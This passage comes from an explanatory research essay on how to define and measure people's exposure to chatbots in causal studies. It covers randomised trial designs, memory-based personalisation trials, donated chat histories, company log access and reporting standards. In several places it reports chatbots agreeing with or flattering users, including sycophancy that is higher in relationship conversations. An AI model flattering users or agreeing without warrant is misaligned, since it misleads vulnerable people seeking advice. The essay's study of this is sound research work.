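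Tossing a coin at every turn also produces little variation in the total dose. Over 20 replies, about 96% of people would get between 6 and 14 agreeing ones, so the trial would provide almost no evidence about someone who gets 19. A better design is to assign each person a rate of agreement first, such as 20%, 50% or 80%, and then toss a coin weighted to that rate at each turn. The researcher should also fix the number of turns. Otherwise people who leave early have lower counts, and the most extreme shares of agreeing replies come from the shortest conversations.

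Researchers on health apps already run *micro-randomised trials*, which randomise each participant many times. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the method to students learning psychotherapy with an AI. For every practice session, the system randomly assigned one of four kinds of review: with or without AI feedback, and with reflection on either the whole session or single utterances. The students decided when to practise, so those who practised more were randomised more often. The analysis estimates only immediate effects. Trials that randomise replies would have the same limitation, because a reply's effect on B's mood is much easier to detect an hour later than a month later. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops methods for estimating long-term effects from such trials.

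An easier option is to use the randomness already present in a model, which doesn't require interfering with the conversation. A researcher with the same model version could run each history through it 100 times and count how often the reply agrees with the user. This would tell her roughly how likely each person was to get the reply they got, and she could use that probability to weight people, as in the marginal structural model described earlier. The method fails at any turn where the model agrees all 100 times, because there are no other replies to compare with agreement.

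Neither approach separates the features of a reply from one another, but two groups of researchers are working on this for single texts. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) intervene inside a model to vary one feature of its text, then use a statistical adjustment to separate that feature from the rest of the content. They show that comparing texts with and without the feature, without this adjustment, gives badly biased estimates. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead uses the model's internal representation of each text to adjust for the other features. This requires an open model, and the feature under study mustn't be completely determined by the others. For example, if every reply that agrees with B also flatters him, no statistical method can separate agreement from flattery.

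Another remedy is what Fresh and Shin call a strong policy, which keeps the chatbot behaving as intended whatever the user does. The steering vector in the relationship-seeking trials is an example. If the uncivil chatbot had been as hard to talk out of its incivility, the therapist's dose would have been closer to the troll's. But a strong policy can strengthen the whole bundle of traits, as the vector did with warmth and sycophancy.

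Researchers can also restrict what either side may say, for instance by offering a menu of replies. The same histories then recur and can be compared, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two possible replies from the chatbot and three possible answers from the user at each turn, five turns allow 7,776 different conversations. In a longer exchange, histories would rarely recur, as in free conversation. Even a short menu-driven exchange imitates B's night poorly, because he can't choose "she never listened to me" if it isn't on the list.

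The simplest remedy is to report only the effect of assignment. This needs the fewest assumptions, and it is the effect a company needs to know when choosing which version to release. The policy must still stay the same throughout the trial, so a model update halfway through would spoil the result. The result also depends on who took part and how they used the chatbot. A null result could mean that incivility is harmless, or it could reflect the sample, for example if most participants were therapists.

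For most trials, the main result should be the effect of assignment, reported with the distribution of received doses in each group. Researchers can add the effect per unit of dose as a secondary estimate if they also report what else the assignment changed. Classifier errors can distort this estimate too, since the received dose is usually measured by a classifier. If the classifier detects only half of the true rise in agreement, the effect per unit will look twice as large as it is.

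### When the assistant adapts to the user

A chatbot with a memory makes it harder to say what a trial assigned. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a Google model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished. In the control group, the model had no personal information. In the survey group, it received a summary of a questionnaire the person filled in beforehand. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and a program rewrote that summary after each session.

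The survey summary stayed the same all week, while the memory group's summary changed under a fixed rule. By Friday, the model was working from what one person had confided over four days, and no two participants had the same version. Fresh and Shin list memory among the things that can undermine a stable policy. One solution is to treat the five sessions as a single long conversation with a fixed rule. The trial then gives a valid estimate of the effect of assigning that rule, but not of the effect of any particular amount of personalisation.

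The participants also supplied the material for that personalisation. A classifier counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts they disclosed. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, although the two groups rated their own openness about the same. The analysis was exploratory, but if the difference is real, the memory led people to disclose more, which provided more material for the next day's summary. The amount of personalisation a person received would then depend partly on earlier personalisation.

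On the first day, when there was nothing yet to remember, people in the memory group were already less inclined than the control group to follow the model's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain this. Both personalised versions had a long set of rules for tailoring replies, including one, missing from the control version, to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. Assignment to the memory group therefore changed the model's manner as well as its memory.

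A cleaner control group would get the same instructions with an empty summary. In the existing data, the change after the first day indicates the effect of memory better than the overall difference between the groups does. Willingness to follow advice rose in all three groups, and it rose no faster with memory than without it.

Most of the changes during the week occurred in every group. People felt closer to the model and found it more competent and more useful with each session, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute this mainly to repeated exposure. But everyone had five sessions, so the trial didn't randomise repetition, and the topic also changed each day. To test the effect of repetition, researchers would have to assign some people fewer sessions and ask everyone the same questions on the same day.

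The researchers could test the effect of memory separately by randomly choosing, halfway through the week, whose summary would keep growing and whose would be frozen. Both groups would have had the same treatment until then, so any later difference would come from what the model stored afterward. They would need to save every version of the summary to reconstruct what the model had to work with on a given day.

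## Which data can measure each definition?

A researcher who runs her own chatbot can save everything, including each version of its memory. Researchers who study people's ordinary use have to rely on records that someone else keeps, and those records limit which doses they can calculate.

Suppose B spends the first 150 minutes of his night with ChatGPT on his phone and the last hour with Claude on his laptop. OpenAI's logs show 150 minutes and Anthropic's show 60. Neither company knows how miserable he was before he started, or whether he sent the message that the assistant drafted. He can report all of this in a survey the next morning, but he will have to guess how often each assistant took his side.

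### Five sources

A company logs every conversation on its own product. Users can download their chat histories and donate them to researchers. A program on a person's phone or computer can record the screen, or just the apps and websites they use. Researchers can survey people about their use. They can also build their own chat interface, which passes participants' messages to a model and stores the whole exchange. The first table compares these sources with the six candidate definitions of dose.

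| Source | Amount of use | Topic | Emotional state | Agreement | Persuasion attempts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Yes, for one product | Yes | Only what users write | Yes, but often not its merits | Yes, with the operator's instructions | Traces in the text |
| Donated histories | Messages and days; minutes are an estimate | Yes | Only what users write | Yes, but often not its merits | Yes, usually without the instructions | Traces in the text |
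| Screen or app recording | Yes, on that device | If it captures text | If it captures text | If it captures text | If it captures text | Partly, by showing what AI use replaces |
| Surveys | Roughly | Roughly | Yes, before and after | Poorly | Poorly | Yes |
| Research interface | Yes, within the study | Yes | Yes, if it asks | Yes, but often not its merits | Yes, with the instructions | Only in a long study |

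The second table covers what else a study of effects needs.

| Source | Links one person's sessions | Several assistants | Model version | Outcomes | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Possible, but many studies sample single conversations | No | Yes | Rarely | People who use other products |
| Donated histories | Yes | If people donate more than one | Yes, for ChatGPT | With a survey | People who won't share their chats |
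| Screen or app recording | Yes | Yes | Only if the screen shows it | With a survey | Other devices, and people who refuse tracking |
| Surveys | If the same people answer again | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes | Whatever people forget |
| Research interface | Usually | Only those it offers | Yes | Yes | Use outside the study |

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected donated chat histories from people who had used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their data. The files include message IDs, creation times and the model used, so a researcher can reconstruct sessions and see when a new model arrived. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used both ChatGPT and Gemini histories, which people were paid to contribute through a data company, Measure Protocol.

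Recording activity on a device can show which assistants someone uses and what else they do. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* describes a browser extension that has collected data from about 10,000 people since November 2022, with 2,000 to 3,000 now active. It also lists plans to release data on generative AI use. But an extension on B's laptop would record his hour with Claude and miss the 150 minutes on his phone.

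A survey can cover both more easily. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* names eleven services and asks how many messages people sent to chatbots in the past seven days. The answers probably have errors like those in self-reported screen time.

Even a research interface may not identify people reliably. WildChat, a public dataset from a free research chatbot, links conversations only by a scrambled version of the user's internet address. Flatmates who share a connection can look like one heavy user, and a person who chats at home and at work can look like two light users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses WildChat to study changes over time, so its results about individual users need caution.

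An interface can collect users' own reports of what they are thinking. *ThoughtTrace* pairs 2,206 conversations with 10,556 thoughts reported by 1,058 users, including why they sent a prompt and how they reacted to a reply. Leading language models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. The reactions are good evidence of the received dose, but the dataset has only about two conversations per person, so it can't measure a habit or a lasting role.

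### Companies have the text, and outside researchers have the outcomes

When the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* came out in 2024, AI companies offered outside researchers no access to usage data. The main concerns were privacy and trade secrets. Researchers could ask people about their lives but saw little of what assistants had written to those people.

In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the system grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic checked every category by hand before sharing it.

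The Stanford study *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used 249,834 randomly sampled conversations, each with a record of the language, the model version and the number of turns. These data are good for describing what happens in conversations, but they don't give anyone's dose, because percentages of conversations don't show how a feature is spread across people. Suppose 100 people have 20 conversations each, and 5% of the conversations contain flattery. Each person may have had one flattering conversation, or five people may have had flattery in all 20 of theirs and the other 95 in none.

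In the Oxford group's early results, Claude's warmth and users' positive feelings tended to appear in the same conversations. These results don't establish whether warm replies cheer people up, cheerful people draw warmer replies, or both.

The outside groups also had trouble checking their questions. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the originals to catch the error. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for the outside groups. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat's data produced misleading categories on Claude's.

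Companies can link one person's conversations without knowing who the person is. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, identified 54,841 people by irreversible codes and sampled up to 20 conversations from each over six months. This is enough to estimate what share of a person's conversations concerned relationships. Measuring a cumulative dose would also require each person's total number of conversations, because a sample of 20 could be all of them or a tenth of them.

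Companies can link conversations to outcomes too. In OpenAI's study of emotional use, Phang and colleagues showed some ChatGPT users an 11-question pop-up survey and linked the answers to each user's internal identifier, so they could compare them with labels for all of that person's conversations on the platform. The questions were mostly about how people saw ChatGPT, and people answered them once, so the survey couldn't show how anyone had changed. The method would work for studying effects if the company repeated the questions and added established measures of well-being. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June economic report that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions, and reported the first results of a survey it had launched in April.

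### Linking the two with consent

Outside researchers can make the same link without a company's help if people donate their histories and answer questionnaires. The largest collection is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. They show, for example, that the share of conversations about health peaks at around 5 and 6 in the morning. But the topic labels were assigned by a classifier that used only the person's side of each conversation, so they can't measure agreement or any other feature of the replies.

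*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) has 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The histories go back to each person's first use, so researchers can measure cumulative doses and detect changes in habits. The accompanying survey recorded only age, gender and country. A researcher could calculate how much ChatGPT agreed with each person over a year, but would have no outcome to compare it with.

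*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a study by University of Pennsylvania researchers, linked people's ChatGPT histories to their task records on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. The same design could link histories to sleep records or monthly mood questionnaires.

It also shows how many people such a study can lose.

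| Stage | People | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the original donation study | 2,884 | 100% |
| Completed it and donated a history | 767 | 27% |
| Supplied a history in the follow-up | 425 | 15% |

The final analysis also required a valid Prolific record and at least one task during the period that the history covered. If the people who drop out have unusual conversations, the remaining doses will be unrepresentative, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) gave 82 US adults a personal report on their year of AI use and kept none of the raw data. Participants could still be reluctant to share because they feared for their privacy or expected to be judged. That would suggest that the most personal conversations go missing, but in the Character.AI study described earlier, people who disclosed more were more likely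 to donate.

Researchers can make donation less daunting by letting participants remove sensitive passages from their chats before uploading them. According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the preprint of the Character.AI study, participants had this option after exporting their chats with a browser extension. This protects privacy but can lower the measured dose, since the removed passages are likely to be the most emotional. Recording how many messages each person removed would at least show how much is missing.

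Consent forms also need to be specific. The form for the Prolific follow-up said that researchers might connect people's answers to "prior research records", but didn't specifically mention ChatGPT histories. The university's ethics board approved the protocol, but participants in a study of breakups and loneliness should know that the "records" include everything they typed to ChatGPT.

### The AI Observatory

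The AI Observatory combines existing public and research datasets instead of collecting new conversations. Its paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, covers about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

Reports give the dataset's size as both 85,633 and 24,521. The journalist Eileen Guo explains in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the first figure is the number of turns, each consisting of a prompt and its reply, and the second is the number of conversations containing those turns. That is about 3.5 turns per conversation and five conversations per person.

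MINT Research's digest *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) lists the seven sources: WildChat, ShareGPT, AI Archive, shared Grok chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Chatbot Arena and the National Internet Observatory. The project labels 145 features of users' messages, replies, turns and whole conversations, and releases the labels without the text. It labels replies separately from users' messages, so researchers can separate the exposure from the user's own contribution, whereas many classifiers mix the two.

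The team also applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations to the whole collection, and found it would have removed 48% of the conversations in it. The table shows how common three kinds of content were among the removed conversations and in Anthropic's analysis.

| Content | Removed conversations | Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
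| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

This filter would keep A's debugging but probably exclude B's night. That is reasonable for Anthropic's economic reports, which are about work, and the company has published separate studies of emotional support and personal guidance. But using the economic data to estimate how much agreement people receive would probably give too low a figure, since Anthropic found that Claude was much more sycophantic in conversations about relationships than in personal guidance as a whole.

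The Observatory's data also has gaps. People may not donate sensitive conversations, and those who share a chat publicly may pick a funny or impressive one. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares three public collections, notes that none is a random sample and doesn't use them to estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics. The Observatory found that WildChat conversations became longer and contained more small talk between 2023 and 2025. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as growing companionship use, but a change in who used WildChat could produce the same trend. Five conversations per person are also too few to show whether anyone developed a relationship with an assistant.

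### The same analysis with another platform's data

Economists estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or help with, and compare this score with changes in employment. Some build the score partly from conversation logs. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much the choice of platform can change the result. They kept the employment data, the statistical model and the task ratings the same, and changed only the source of the conversation shares, using ten versions from Claude and Copilot.

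The estimated relationship with employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Replacing Anthropic's consumer data with its enterprise data reversed the sign of the relationship. Even within the consumer data, the earliest release implied that a standard increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points, while the latest implied a decrease of 0.22 points.

The reason is that each platform attracts different people. Yin and Ogut measure this with a ratio:

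representation = share of the platform's conversations ÷ share of the workforce

People in computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer Claude conversations but hold 3.4% of US jobs, a ratio of about 9.4. Food preparation workers produce 0.7% of conversations and hold 8.8% of jobs, a ratio of about 0.08. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% for Anthropic's data and by 42% for Copilot's.

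Estimates of the average dose of agreement or emotional talk can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that recently separated people receive an average of 40 unwarranted agreements a month and everyone else receives 5. If 10% of all AI users have recently separated, the average dose across all users is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5. On a platform where they make up 30% of users, the average is 15.5. Ten million more conversations from that platform would make its average more precise but no closer to 8.5.

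A researcher who knows both percentages can reweight the groups and recover 8.5, but she still has to assume that separated people on this platform talk to the assistant the same way as separated people elsewhere. Yin and Ogut have the same problem with workers in one occupation, because a nurse who uses Claude may use it for different tasks than a nurse who uses something else.

### What a usage report should disclose

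*A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to spot such problems in published reports. The Microsoft-led team reviewed 40 documents and divided a report on AI use into three parts: the question it answers, the method, and the sample of systems, users and interactions. They distinguish seven types of question, including who uses AI, where, when, for what and why.

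They then applied the framework to 111 documents from major AI developers. Few documents reported when or where people used AI, and they covered potential uses more often than actual ones. Many described their methods too vaguely or drew conclusions too general for their data. Missing times are a particular problem for measuring dose, because without them A's use over a week looks the same as B's use in one night.

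### What to record

The right definition of dose may change after a study ends, so researchers should keep enough to calculate several. At a minimum, they should record:

- **The time of every message**, with the user's time zone. This gives minutes, days, gaps and late-night use under any definition of a session.
- **Every turn in order**, with the user's messages separate from the replies. Where researchers can't keep the text, they should keep labels for each message.
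- **The model version for each reply**, since an update can change the dose without changing the minutes.
- **Memory and other settings**, including custom instructions, the chatbot's persona and what it had stored at the start of each session. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) had donated Character.AI transcripts without these configurations, so its estimates for that platform average over many user-made characters.
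- **Other assistants the person used**, and roughly how much, so that a move from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't look like quitting.
- **The person's state before the session**, from a question or two about mood and what has just happened, and whom they would otherwise have asked.
- **The classifier's exact prompt and model version.** In the Rutgers data, 10.2% of conversations are mainly about health, but the figure is 22% when a classifier reads every conversation for health content and emotional support counts as health.
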